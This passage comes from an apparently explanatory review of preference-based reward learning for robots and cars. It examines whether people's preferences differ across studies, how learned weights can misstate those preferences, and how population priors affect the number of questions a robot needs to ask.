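The agreement on speed and collisions is weaker evidence of shared preferences than it seems. Before the study, the researchers learned a general set of weights from 50 of these question sequences and used the resulting posterior as everyone's prior, so that each person would start with reasonable, legal driving. The shared prior pulls people's estimates together, especially on features their answers gave little information about. The lane position weights varied despite this pull, which makes it more likely that people's answers really did differ. The differences could still be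 due to chance, and Bıyık gives no standard errors to check this.

The study did not find clear changes of mood. For each person, the two sets of weights pointed in roughly the same direction. The average reward for the driving in the question database differed between the two sets by 6 to 12 per cent, depending on the person. These figures may overstate the change, because scaling all the weights down by 10 per cent would change the average reward by 10 per cent without changing the order of any two trajectories.

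Participants also rated how much they would like to ride in cars that followed each set of weights. They preferred both sets to altered versions, but the set they liked better did not clearly depend on the driving they had just watched. Bıyık calls the results on mood inconclusive. One likely reason is that a simple simulator does not make people angry or frustrated, so their reactions to it are weak evidence of how they would feel in real traffic.

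### Walking in an exoskeleton

An exoskeleton moves the wearer's own legs, so people might differ more about how it should walk than about how a simulated car should drive. *Preference-Based Learning for Exoskeleton Gait Optimization* (Tucker, Novoseller and colleagues, 2019) tested this with Atalante, a motorised exoskeleton that Wandercraft developed for people with impaired leg movement. The researchers also measured the wearers' energy use, but this did not help to predict preferences, because the motors power the walking.

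Their method, CoSpar, learns a smooth curve that gives each gait a score, instead of using a weighted sum of features. It assumes that similar gaits have similar scores. The curve can be highest at a medium step length, whereas with a weighted sum of the exoskeleton's settings, if longer steps are better at all, the longest step is best.

Before each trial, CoSpar draws one plausible curve from the posterior and selects the gait that scores highest on it. The wearer walks in that gait for as long as they like, compares it with the previous one, and can ask for longer or shorter steps. Three people without mobility impairments completed 20 trials each, with 15 possible step lengths between 8 and 18 centimetres.

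Each person then walked in three gaits, taken from the top, middle and bottom of their learned curve, and ranked them without being told which was which. All three people ranked the gaits in the order CoSpar predicted. Random rankings would have only a 1 in 216 chance of matching, so CoSpar had learned something about what these people liked.

Tucker and colleagues describe the three people's best gaits as "similar but distinct". The rankings cannot show whether these gaits differed, because each person compared only gaits from their own curve. If all three had preferred the same step length, their rankings would still have matched the predictions. To show a difference, the researchers would have had to let each person compare their own best gait with the other two people's.

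#### Six people and six settings

In *Human Preference-Based Learning for High-dimensional Optimization of Exoskeleton Walking Gaits*, Tucker, Cheng and colleagues (2020) extended the method to six settings. Ten values for each setting would give a million possible gaits, too many to score after every trial. The new method, LineCoSpar, draws a random line through the best gait found so far. It scores only the gaits along that line and those that already have feedback.

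Six people without mobility impairments each tried 30 gaits. Each person then compared the gait LineCoSpar predicted they would like best with four random ones, without knowing that this test had begun. The table shows each person's predicted best gait and how many of these comparisons it won.

| Person | Step length (cm) | Step duration (s) | Step width (cm) | Step height (cm) | Pelvis roll (°) | Pelvis pitch (°) | Comparisons won |
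|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.4 | 0.94 | 27.8 | 6.7 | 6.4 | 10.9 | 3 of 4 |
| 2 | 13.6 | 1.04 | 28.5 | 6.8 | 6.4 | 12.4 | 4 of 4 |
| 3 | 13.7 | 0.92 | 27.9 | 6.9 | 8.6 | 11.4 | 4 of 4 |
| 4 | 12.7 | 0.99 | 26.8 | 6.5 | 6.7 | 12.7 | 1 of 4 |
| 5 | 16.1 | 1.05 | 25.8 | 6.9 | 7.3 | 13.2 | 4 of 4 |
| 6 | 17.7 | 1.11 | 25.6 | 6.6 | 7.7 | 13.5 | 4 of 4 |

The best step lengths cover almost the whole permitted range, from 8 to 18 centimetres, with a standard deviation of 3.2 centimetres. Step lengths picked at random from that range would have a standard deviation of 2.9 centimetres, so the spread alone doesn't show whether the six people have very different tastes or the method learned nothing about step length.

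People preferred the predicted gait to the random one in 20 of 24 comparisons, so the method probably learned something about their preferences. However, person 4 preferred the random gait in three of four comparisons, so that row of the table probably does not describe what person 4 likes.

People whose best steps were longer also tended to have longer step durations (a correlation of 0.77) and more forward pelvis pitch (0.86). Unrelated errors would not usually produce this pattern, so it hints at real differences between people, although six people are too few to confirm them.

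#### Opposite kinds of stability

Better evidence comes from Tucker and colleagues, who tried to explain why people chose the gaits they did. A walker is statically stable if their centre of mass stays above the supporting foot or feet, so they could pause at any moment without falling. In a more dynamic gait, the body tips forward during part of each step and the next footfall catches it. The researchers tested one measure that favours static stability and another that favours dynamic stability.

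They also fitted a four-part cost function to five people's choices and used it to predict the sixth person's choices, leaving out each person in turn. This directly tests whether people differ, because a function fitted to five people should work for the sixth if everyone likes the same kind of gait.

| Person | Predicted from the other five people | Predicted by dynamic stability | Predicted by static stability |
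|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 100% | 50% |
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| 3 | 62.5% | 50% | 37.5% |
| 4 | 75% | 75% | 50% |
| 5 | 12.5% | 12.5% | 100% |
| 6 | 87.5% | 37.5% | 75% |

Static stability predicted all of person 5's choices, while the function fitted to the other people predicted 12.5 per cent of them, much worse than tossing a coin. Person 1 always chose in line with dynamic stability. The gait that person 1 liked least and the gait that person 5 liked most were both close to statically stable.

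Tucker and colleagues describe person 5 as the only exception to a general preference for dynamic gaits. But static stability also predicted person 6's choices better than dynamic stability did. The function fitted to the other five people predicted them even better, so person 6 may have shared the group's taste in some other respect.

These percentages come from four test comparisons per person. They are multiples of one-eighth, so the researchers may have scored each comparison more than once or counted ties as half. Random guessing would get all four comparisons right one time in 16, and the researchers tried two measures on six people, so a single perfect score is weak evidence of a real difference. The evidence is stronger for person 5, because two opposing measures and the prediction from the other people all support the same conclusion.

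Tucker and colleagues expect people with paraplegia, for whom Atalante is intended, to have different preferences from their six participants. They also note that anyone's preferences may change with experience. None of the six had worn an exoskeleton before, and each spent only about an hour walking in Atalante.

### Shaking hands with a robot dog

In *Learning Human-Robot Handshaking Preferences for Quadruped Robots* (Chappuis, Bellegarda and Ijspeert, 2024), a four-legged robot sat on its hind legs, raised a front foot, and shook hands for three seconds when a person took hold of the foot. The study had 25 participants, more than any other in this section. They were aged 20 to 35, and each compared ten random pairs of handshakes, which differed in amplitude, frequency and stiffness.

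The robot then gave each person the handshake it had learned for them. Nineteen were happy with it, five were neutral and one was displeased. Each person also compared their handshake with six slightly altered versions, and overall they preferred the learned one in 71.5 per cent of comparisons.

| Setting | Range | Average preferred value | Spread between people | Spread of random values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
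| Amplitude (cm) | 1 to 10 | 4.9 | 1.15 | 2.6 |
| Frequency (Hz) | 1 to 3.5 | 2.1 | 0.39 | 0.72 |
| Stiffness | 30 to 200 | 91 | 22 | 49 |

People's preferred settings were about half as spread out as random values would be, which might mean that most people like similar handshakes. Some of this spread must be error. With three features, an alignment score of 0.95 requires at least six answers, and 19 if each answer provides 0.28 bit, so ten answers may not be enough. Chappuis and colleagues give no standard error for individual people. If the standard error for amplitude were 0.8 centimetres, the true spread would be about 0.8 centimetres. If it were 1.15 centimetres, there would be no evidence that people differ in their preferred amplitude.

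It is also unclear how the robot arrived at these settings. Chappuis and colleagues describe the reward as a weighted sum of amplitude, frequency and stiffness, and such a sum is always highest at one end of each range. But the preferred values were mostly near the middle, so the method must include another step that they do not explain. If that step starts from typical values and moves only a little with each answer, it would make people's preferences look more alike than they are.

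Women's average amplitude was 5.2 centimetres and men's was 4.6. With 11 women and 14 men, chance could easily produce a difference of this size. The high satisfaction scores do not show that people differ either, because nobody tried a handshake the robot had learned for somebody else.

### Carrying a knife past a person

A person may also want a robot to keep different distances at different times. For example, most people care more about a robot's distance from the stove when the stove is hot. *Context Matters* (Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu, 2025) calls a feature calibrated when the robot has learned how the situation changes that feature's importance. To learn this, the robot shows a person two situations and asks in which one it better respects a single feature, such as distance from the stove.

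Twelve people aged 22 to 65 (average 29) taught a simulated robot arm two such relationships: how the sharpness of a utensil should affect its distance from a person, and how the heat of a stove should affect its distance from the stove. Before answering 100 questions about each, they described in a sentence or two what they wanted. One reviewer then sorted the descriptions into groups.

Six people gave the same general description of the distance to keep from a person, that sharper utensils should stay further away. Two others agreed on a more specific version, in which spoons and spatulas count as equally sharp, and the remaining four each had their own. One of the four wanted a personal zone that no utensil should enter, with a larger zone for sharper ones. For the stove, seven people gave the general description and five had their own versions. One of the five wanted the robot to stay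 at least half the countertop's width away whenever the stove was on, however hot it was.

The researchers conclude that personalisation is crucial. But the reviewer grouped people by their written descriptions, not by what the robot learned, and partly by how specific those descriptions were. Someone who wrote only that sharper utensils should stay further away may also have wanted a personal zone without thinking to mention it. Two people with the same general description may have had quite different distances in mind. The counts of six and seven are of people who wrote something general, so the number who wanted the same behaviour could be higher or lower.

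In their descriptions, all twelve people wanted the robot to take at least as much care with sharp utensils as with blunt ones. The instructions encouraged this agreement, since they asked people to teach the robot how sharpness or heat should affect its distance. People disagreed mostly about details, such as how far away is far enough and whether extra distance still matters beyond that point.

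Participants also rated how well the robot had captured their preferences, on a scale from 4 to 28. The average score was 12.3 when the robot ignored the situation, 19.4 after it had learned from 25 answers, and 22.7 after 100. This shows that the situation matters to people, but it doesn't show that the robot had to learn how it matters separately for each person, because participants didn't rate what the robot had learned from someone else.

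The study's data could settle the question, because everyone answered the same 100 questions about each relationship. Without estimating any weights, researchers could count how often two people gave different answers. To find out how much of that disagreement was error, they would also need to repeat some questions and see how often people contradicted themselves.

### Where people agree and where they differ

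The table shows how far each study allows a check for estimation error.

| Study | People | Main difference between people | Can researchers separate it from error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving and tossing | 10 | Choice of basket; two unusual drivers | Yes, by splitting each person's 150 answers |
| Driving with two moods | 10 | Lane position and road edges | Partly, because everyone shared an informative prior |
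| CoSpar | 3 | Step length | No, too few people |
| LineCoSpar | 6 | Static or dynamic stability | Partly, by predicting each person from the others |
| Handshakes | 25 | Amplitude, frequency and stiffness | Not from the published averages |
| Calibrated features | 12 | Safe distances and where they stop mattering | Partly, from the answers to shared questions |

None of the studies reports the variance calculation. The best evidence for real differences between people is the choice of basket, where people could say which one they wanted, and person 5's preference for static stability, which the other people's choices did not predict.

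Across the tasks, people mostly agree about what is good and bad. They want cars to avoid collisions and make progress, and robots to keep knives away from people. They differ more over matters of degree, such as how far a robot should stay from a stove, and over goals the task leaves open, such as which basket to hit.

This pattern is plausible, but the studies' design may have produced part of it. In the two driving studies, where people agreed most about speed and collisions, the researchers had either told them what to aim for or started everyone from the same weights. People differed more clearly where they could choose the goal themselves.

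The samples are also small, with 3 to 25 people in each study, and mostly young where the researchers report ages. If one person in ten holds a preference, there is a 35 per cent chance that nobody in a group of ten will hold it. Older passengers, or people who rely on an exoskeleton every day, might differ from these participants more than the participants differed from one another.

Researchers can find differences only in the features they measure. Neither driving study had a feature for how hard the car brakes, so two people who disagreed strongly about braking could have ended up with the same weights. The size of a difference also depends on the units. Measuring step length in millimetres instead of centimetres would have made its weights, and their spread between people, ten times smaller without changing anyone's preferences.

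## When do learned weights misstate what a person wants?

Asking more questions reduces estimation error, but some errors remain however many answers a person gives. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, point out that several reward functions often fit the data equally well, even with unlimited data, so a robot can predict every answer correctly and still be wrong about why the person gave it.

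### Features that rise and fall together

Suppose a car measures speed and jerk (how abruptly its acceleration changes), and in every pair it shows, each extra unit of speed brings half a unit of jerk. The difference in reward between the two trajectories is then

w·(φ(A) − φ(B)) = (w_speed + 0.5 × w_jerk) × difference in speed

If each unit of speed brings half a unit of jerk in every question, weights of (1, 0), (2, −2) and (3, −4) on speed and jerk all give a reward of 1 per unit of speed, so they predict each answer with the same probability. A passenger with weights (1, 0) doesn't mind jerk, while one with (3, −4) dislikes it strongly, but the robot can't tell them apart however many of these questions it asks. Which weights it estimates depends on its prior. A wrong estimate matters on a rough road, where each unit of speed brings a full unit of jerk. There, the passenger with (1, 0)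 still wants to go faster, while the one with (3, −4) wants to slow down.

Real features are rarely perfectly correlated, but a strong correlation still slows learning. If the differences in speed and in jerk between the two options being compared have a correlation of 0.9, the robot needs roughly five times as many answers to estimate each weight as precisely as with uncorrelated features.

*Preference-Adaptive Control in Autonomous Driving* (Mo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a learning system on three simulated passengers whose preferences the researchers wrote. Each passenger has a formula for their emotion at every moment, and prefers the drive with the higher average. Alice's formula contains only speed. Bob gains 1 point for each metre per second of speed, and loses 2 for each unit of forward acceleration or braking, 3 for each unit of sideways acceleration, and 4 for each point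 of motion sickness on a scale from 0 to 10. Zoey likes speed, but gets a very large penalty whenever her sickness reaches 1. The researchers gave each passenger a low, medium or high susceptibility to motion sickness, and the system learned from 256 drives in each case.

| Passenger | Susceptibility | Weight on speed | Weight on sickness | Weight on acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob | Low | 0.14 | 0.81 | 0.06 |
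| Bob | Medium | 0.20 | 0.65 | 0.15 |
| Bob | High | 0.55 | 0.03 | 0.42 |
| Zoey | Low | 0.87 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Zoey | Medium | 0.82 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Zoey | High | 0.61 | 0.06 | 0.33 |

Alice's learned weights were roughly right, with 0.87 to 0.98 on speed. But Bob's learned weight on sickness fell from 0.81 to 0.03, although his formula never changed. Mo and colleagues warn that the learned weights measure how much each of the controller's features helps to explain Bob's choices, and are not estimates of his own coefficients.

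The shape of the features is part of the reason. The controller's cost for sickness is nearly flat up to 0.75, then about 120 times as steep from 0.75 to 1. Bob loses 4 points per unit of sickness at every level, so once his drives reach the steep part, a far smaller weight matches his dislike. In the test drives, his sickness peaked on average at 0.84 with high susceptibility, but only at 0.56 with medium and 0.37 with low.

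Zoey is a clearer case of correlated features. Her formula doesn't contain acceleration, but the weight on it rose from 0.03 to 0.33 as she became more susceptible to sickness. Acceleration makes her sick, so a penalty on acceleration can have a similar effect to a penalty on sickness. The system also started with a third of the weight on each feature, so the 0.33 may just be the starting weight, left in place because her choices contained little information about acceleration. Either way, a designer who read her weights would wrongly conclude that she dislikes acceleration in itself. The weights had almost stopped changing by the end of the learning drives, so a stable estimate can still be wrong.

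The passengers' average emotion still improved in seven of the nine cases, compared with driving that used equal weights. This is weak evidence of better behaviour, because each case had only four test drives, and in two of Alice's three cases only one of the four drives improved. Simpler systems, which used speed and one of the other two features, produced the best average emotion in eight of the nine cases.

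The best remedy is to ask questions in situations where features that usually occur together do not, as *CRED* can by choosing the surroundings. A car could ask a person to compare a fast, smooth stretch of motorway with a slow, bumpy one. Mo and colleagues' system could only pair drives it had already completed.

Another remedy is to ask people why they made their choices. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) splits the learned reward into a part that matches the person's stated reason and a remainder, and uses the matching part to explain the choice. A stricter version also requires the remainder to be equal for both of the trajectories being compared. This version works best when a few recurring reasons explain most choices.

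### A feature the robot does not have

Suppose a passenger hates hard braking and doesn't care about the gap to other cars, but the car measures only speed and gap. In the trajectories it shows her, each extra unit of gap comes with half a unit less braking. If she loses 2 points of satisfaction for each unit of braking, she answers exactly like someone who gains 1 point for each unit of gap. The car learns a gap weight of 1, which works well until another driver cuts in and the car brakes hard to restore the gap.

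Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, produced this failure with a simulated robot that feeds a patient with a spoon. A program used a true reward, which depended partly on what happened to the food, to compare trajectories, and a neural network learned from its answers. The resulting robot succeeded in 97 per cent of runs when the network could observe the food, but in only 4 per cent when it couldn't. In the second case, the network had put too much weight on the distance between spoon and mouth, so the robot brought the spoon close but spilled the food.

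A robot trained directly on the true reward succeeded 99 per cent of the time without observing the food. The robot could therefore do the task without this feature, but leaving it out made the task too hard to learn from comparisons.

The right feature in the wrong form can cause similar problems. Zoey's preference has a threshold, which a smooth weighted cost can only approximate. With high susceptibility, one of her four test drives after learning went past the threshold for 7.75 seconds, and her average emotion fell from 0.7 to −33. The fall is so large because of the huge penalty in her formula, but crossing the threshold is still a real failure. If a passenger has a hard limit, the car should treat it as a constraint instead of trading it against speed.

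#### Can the robot notice that something is missing?

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, treat a low β as a sign that the robot's features may not capture what the person wants. In their example, a person pushes a robot arm down to keep cups close to the table, but the robot has no feature for height above the table. An ordinary learner would treat the push as evidence about the features it does have. Their robot estimates β together with the weights. If the push looks nearly random under every possible set of weights, the estimated β is low and the robot learns little from the push.

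An earlier version of this work, *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018), reports that the approach significantly reduced unintended learning from irrelevant corrections and still learned from relevant ones. But the approach doesn't identify the missing feature. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that a robot may explain the input fairly well with the features it has and mistake the rest for slight noise.

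That mistake is especially easy to make with comparisons, because some set of weights can explain almost any single answer. Repeating questions would help, because a person who contradicts themselves on the same pair is answering noisily. If they answer each pair consistently, but answer differently on two pairs with the same differences in every listed feature, something unlisted is probably affecting their choices.

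### Careless or indifferent?

Answers depend only on the product of β and w, so a careless person with strong preferences can look the same as a careful person with weak ones. Suppose the commuter, whose weights are (3, 1), answers carelessly, with a β of 0.25. She picks the quick pass over the wide one 55 per cent of the time. Someone with weights (0.75, 0.25) and a β of 1 does the same. Yet the wide pass gives the commuter 0.8 less reward than the quick one, and gives the other person only 0.2 less.

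With one passenger, this confusion is often harmless, because the car's driving depends only on the direction of w. It matters when the car has to weigh one person's preferences against another's. With the commuter and her father both on board, the wide pass has a total reward of 4.8 and the quick pass 4.0. Suppose the father didn't concentrate on the questions and answered with a β of 0.25, while the car assumed 1. The car then estimates his weights as (0.25, 0.75) instead of (1, 3), and the totals become 2.55 for the wide pass and 2.95 for the quick one, so it chooses the quick pass even though he wanted the wide one.

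Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, show that when someone ignores a feature while demonstrating a task, the demonstrations fit any weight on it equally well, so the robot cannot tell whether the person is indifferent to the feature or was busy with something else. Their method treats wide variation in a feature between demonstrations as a sign of this problem, and the robot then asks the person about that feature.

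#### When the robot assumes the wrong β

Setting β too high makes the robot overreact to mistakes. In the earlier example with four kinds of passenger, suppose a passenger at 60 degrees mistakenly picks the faster option. The probability of 60 degrees falls from 0.25 to 0.16 if the car assumes a β of 2, but to 0.01 if it assumes 10. With a β of 10, the car then needs strong contrary evidence to recover.

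In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) found that overestimating β in simulated grid worlds increased regret much more than underestimating it, so they recommend erring on the low side. One of their supporting proofs is flawed. It concludes that if a person never errs, their true reward is always among the most likely estimates, whatever β the robot assumes. But in the earlier example, a passenger at 30 degrees who never errs also picks the faster option, which makes 0 degrees the most likely estimate. The simulations still support the recommendation.

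Ghosal and colleagues estimate each person's β by asking them to act on an assigned preference with a known reward. This fixes the size of w, so any remaining inconsistency must come from β. In simulation, 20 such answers worked nearly as well as knowing the true β. The method also helped with some systematic errors, such as short-sightedness, but not with excessive optimism.

Seven people then tested it, giving five comparisons and five demonstrations for each of five assigned rewards. Fitting β improved learning from demonstrations, which slippery controls had made difficult. It made little difference for comparisons, because people answered those almost perfectly. People can probably apply an assigned reward in a grid world more consistently than their own taste in driving, so β may still matter for comparisons in other settings.

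Even without a known reward, a few very easy questions could expose carelessness if careless people sometimes choose at random. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes a model in which people follow the usual formula 90 per cent of the time and otherwise pick at random. Someone like that gets even the easiest questions wrong 5 per cent of the time, while a careful person with weak preferences almost never does.

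The robot can also vary β from one answer to the next. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) lowers β for feedback on language models when cognitive biases are likely to distort people's judgement. This limits the influence of unreliable answers, but someone has to predict which answers those are.

#### Response times

How long people take to answer gives the robot more information. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) uses a drift-diffusion model, in which a person gathers noisy evidence until it reaches a threshold for one option or the other. The evidence drifts at a speed μ, the difference in reward, and the threshold a describes how cautious the person is. With a standard amount of noise,

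P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2aμ))

average time = (a/μ) × tanh(aμ)

As with β and w, the choices depend only on the product of a and μ, but the response times also depend on their ratio. Suppose one person has a threshold a of 1 and a reward difference μ of 0.4, and a hastier person has a threshold of 0.5 and a difference of 0.8. Both pick A 69 per cent of the time, but the hastier person takes a quarter as long on average.

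*ResponseRank* (2025) reviews evidence that faster answers often go with stronger preferences. *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) found that response times improved preference estimates in an experiment where people chose between earlier and later rewards.

Response times solve only part of the problem. Doubling the drift, the threshold and the noise together leaves the choices and response times unchanged, so a robot can separate haste from indifference only if it assumes that everyone's evidence is equally noisy. Even then, a distracted person may look indifferent. People also have to watch the robot's trajectories before they answer, which adds time unrelated to their preferences.

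### What people think the robot can do

The commuter likes quick passes, but she may not trust this car to make one. Suppose she thinks it has a one in ten chance of misjudging the narrow gap, and that a misjudgment would lower the pass's value by 10. The quick pass is then worth 1.6 to her instead of 2.6, so she picks the wide pass, which is worth 1.8. The car learns a large weight on the gap, although she chose the wide pass because she doubted its steering.

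Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, tested whether such beliefs affect people's answers. One group first watched a video of a simulated car driving well, a second saw it drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of legal drives. In each pair, one drive was faster and the other left more room for error.

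People who watched a video of the crash chose the cautious drive more often than people who watched a video of good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, and neither group differed clearly from the people who saw no video. The analysis covered 138 of the 259 participants and included only answers they gave with extremely high confidence. The instructions also described the answers as a way to improve the car, which encouraged people to think about what it might do later. The study therefore shows that beliefs can shift preferences, but it doesn't measure how much they do in ordinary use.

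A person's mistaken belief about how a robot moves can make the robot's behaviour worse. Dandekar and colleagues simulated an agent crossing a grid next to a cliff, and varied both how often it moved at random and how often the simulated person thought it did. When the agent never moved at random, its average return was 7.9 if the person knew this, but 3.5 if the person thought half its moves were random. When half its moves were random, the return was −7.4 if the person knew this and −8.5 if the person thought none were. Accurate beliefs gave the best result at three of the four noise levels, but when a tenth of the moves were random, the return was higher if the person thought none were.

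The researchers recommend telling people about the robot's limits, or showing them its current behaviour between rounds of questions. Another option is to model people's beliefs directly. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) assumes that people score an unfinished trajectory by the reward so far plus the reward they expect to follow. The method estimates these two parts separately, so it recovers the same reward from two people who share a goal but have different expectations. But it has to learn each person's expectations as well as their reward, which makes it a poor fit for a robot that can ask only ten questions.

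### Do people know which driving style they want?

The students in Basu and colleagues' driving study preferred a more defensive style than their own without realising it. The researchers scored how defensive each style was from features such as following distance and speed in turns. The score of the style a student preferred correlated at 0.86 with the score of the style they thought was most like their own, but that perceived style correlated at only 0.40 with how they actually drove. Depending on the task, 46 to 67 per cent of students failed to recognise their own driving. One of them, riding in a car that copied their lane change, said it left more room than they would have.

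If asked whether a car should drive like them, many of these students would say yes and then dislike the result. Comparisons avoid this problem because people judge the ride itself. The correlation of 0.86 between the students' preference and similarity ratings may arise partly because they gave both ratings in the same interview and assumed that any driving they liked resembled their own.

The gap between the students' preferred and actual driving styles also depended on the task (p = 0.01). They wanted noticeably more defensive driving than their own when changing lanes ahead of a fast car and when turning left at a traffic light, but not when changing lanes behind a slowing car or turning right on green. Basu and colleagues conclude that preferences change with context.

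The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, partly because the tests count each student's four tasks as separate observations. The options also differed between tasks. Behind the slowing car, the aggressive and defensive styles had similar scores (−0.8 and −0.2), so students who wanted to be much more cautious had no way to show it. The scores were further apart in the lane change ahead of a fast car (−0.9 and 1.3).

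Even a real difference between tasks would not prove that anyone's weights change. The commuter's weights stay the same when she accepts a narrow gap behind the lorry and wants a larger one on the wider road. Researchers would have to find that no single set of weights predicts a person's choices in both situations. If they did, the robot could learn how the situation changes each weight, as researchers tried to do in the studies of calibrated features and changing moods. A simpler remedy is to ask the questions in the kinds of traffic where the car will drive.

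### Which errors change what the robot does?

| Source of error | Only the weights are wrong | Behaviour also goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Correlated features | While the features keep moving together | In new situations where they come apart |
| Missing feature | While a listed feature stands in for it | When the robot can improve the listed feature at the missing one's expense |
| Confusing β with the length of w | When the robot serves one person | At once, if it weighs that person against someone else |
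| Assuming too high a β | When later answers correct the direction of w | At once, if a mistake has changed that direction |
| Beliefs about the robot | While the beliefs are accurate | At once if they are false, or later if the robot improves |
| Context | In situations like those in the questions | In other situations |

*A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues, 2024) describes another way, besides maximum regret, to avoid questions that make no difference to behaviour. The method chooses questions that distinguish between rewards only if those rewards differ in their effects, for example in how they rank possible behaviours. It outperformed ordinary information gain in tests that included an assistive robot moving to a new setting. But the designer has to decide in advance which differences will matter.

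The robot can also create new situations itself, sooner than a designer expects. When it searches for the trajectory with the highest estimated reward, it may find one unlike any the person compared. Tien and colleagues demonstrated this in three simulated tasks, with more than 52,000 comparisons for each.

| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
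|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 97% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a patient | 98% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 93% | 1% | 97% |

In the feeding task, nearly all the training trajectories approached the mouth from the front. The network learned to reward movement towards the back of the head because this had coincided with bringing the spoon closer. When the robot optimised that reward, it moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the patient's head. In the reaching task, fast movement correlated slightly with high reward, so the robot folded its arm and spun. Noisy answers made such failures worse, while accuracy on new comparisons stayed high.

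A neural network can pick up many more chance patterns than a weighted sum of four features, so these results probably exaggerate the danger for the simpler models. But a weighted sum that used the same front-to-back distance would also send the spoon past the mouth.

Predicting held-out answers is therefore not a sufficient test. The robot should also show people the trajectories its learned weights rank highest, including any that turn out badly, and ask about them. On a real robot this conflicts with safety, since a filter that blocks dangerous trajectories also hides them from the person. For this reason, Merker and colleagues showed their coffee-carrying trajectories in simulation. They also cite evidence that reward models trained only on acceptable behaviour give too much reward to behaviour people would reject.

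## Can other people's answers reduce the number of questions?

A car that has already questioned a hundred passengers can start learning the next passenger's preferences from a population prior, a distribution over that passenger's weights built from other people's answers. How many questions this saves depends on how much people differ, and on whether the car's records show which answers came from the same person.

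### What a population prior is worth

In the earlier example, people's true weights on speed had a variance of 0.0275, and an estimate from one person's own answers had an error variance of 0.0625. If both follow bell curves, the best guess about a new passenger is a weighted average:

best guess = 0.31 × own estimate + 0.69 × population mean

The weight of 0.31 is 0.0275 / (0.0275 + 0.0625), the share of the observed variance that comes from real differences between people. Statisticians call this weighting shrinkage because it pulls each person's estimate towards the mean.

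| What the car uses | Expected squared error |
|---|---|
| The passenger's own answers | 0.0625 |
| The population mean, with no questions | 0.0275 |
| Both | 0.019 |

With this little data, using only other people's answers works better than using only the passenger's, because the error in estimating a passenger's preferences from their own answers is larger than the differences between people.

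Suppose the error variance of 0.0625 came from ten answers and is inversely proportional to the number of answers. Without the prior, the passenger would need to give about 33 answers to reach 0.019, so the prior replaces about 23 answers. For a feature on which people's true weights have ten times the variance, it replaces only two or three. A car with a good prior should therefore ask mostly about the features on which people disagree, and it will do so if it chooses questions by information gain.

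The car has to estimate the prior from data. If it estimates the population mean from ten earlier passengers, the expected squared error rises from 0.019 to about 0.023, still far below 0.0625. But ten passengers are too few to estimate the variance well, so the weight of 0.31 could be badly wrong.

#### Who loses from it

Shrinkage reduces the error on average but increases it for people whose preferences are far from the mean. In the example, the expected squared error rises for anyone whose squared distance from the mean exceeds the error variance plus twice the true variance, or 0.1175. This threshold is a little more than two standard deviations from the mean, and about 4 per cent of people on a bell curve are beyond it. For a passenger three standard deviations away, the expected squared error is 0.125, twice what it would be without the prior. Person 5 in the exoskeleton study may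 be a real example, since a prior based on the other five wearers would have started the estimate in the wrong direction.

A prior can also have the wrong shape. If half of all passengers are like the commuter, with weights (3, 1), and half are like her father, with (1, 3), the population mean is (2, 2), which matches no passenger. A better prior gives each kind of passenger a probability of 0.5. With β = 1, one choice of the quick pass behind the lorry then raises the probability of the commuter's weights to 80 per cent, and three such choices raise it to 99 per cent. Without information from other people, learning the two weights would take about 12 answers at 0.28 bit each. However, using this prior requires knowing that the two groups exist and what each wants.

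### Finding the groups when answers have no names

Suppose a manufacturer has thousands of comparisons but no record of who gave them. If half its customers rank three passes in the order x, y, z and the other half rank them z, y, x, every pair splits 50–50. The split is the same if half rank them y, x, z and half rank them z, x, y, or if everyone chooses by tossing a coin, so no number of anonymous pairwise answers can tell these three populations apart.

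Asking each person to rank all three passes would settle it, but rankings of three can fail in the same way when there are more options. *MoPLEx* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of language models, gives an example with four options. In one population, half the people rank them A, B, C, D and half B, A, D, C. In another, half rank them A, B, D, C and half B, A, C, D. People in both populations disagree about A and B and about C and D, and the populations differ only in which opinions go together. A ranking of three options never contains both disputed pairs, so it cannot show which opinions go together.

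How long do the rankings have to be? Myers, Bıyık and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings*, which came out two years before their study of questions asked while driving, use a theorem about people who make errors according to the usual ranking model. It guarantees that rankings of K trajectories can identify M groups if

M ≤ ⌊(K − 2)/2⌋!

The brackets mean rounding down, and the exclamation mark means a factorial. Six trajectories are enough for two groups, and eight are enough for six groups. "Identify" means that only one combination of group rewards and group sizes would fit an unlimited number of answers, except in cases so rare that randomly drawn rewards would never produce them.

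The theorem comes from *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models* (Zhao, Piech and Xia, 2016), and its condition is sufficient but not necessary. The paper also proves that for two groups, rankings of four options are enough, with no exceptions, and that exceptions exist whenever the number of options is less than twice the number of groups.

#### Are pairs really useless?

Myers and colleagues turned to rankings because researchers can construct cases in which pairwise answers do not identify the groups. However, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) proved in *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* that two groups who answer according to the logistic choice model are almost always identifiable from anonymous pairwise answers if there are at least five options.

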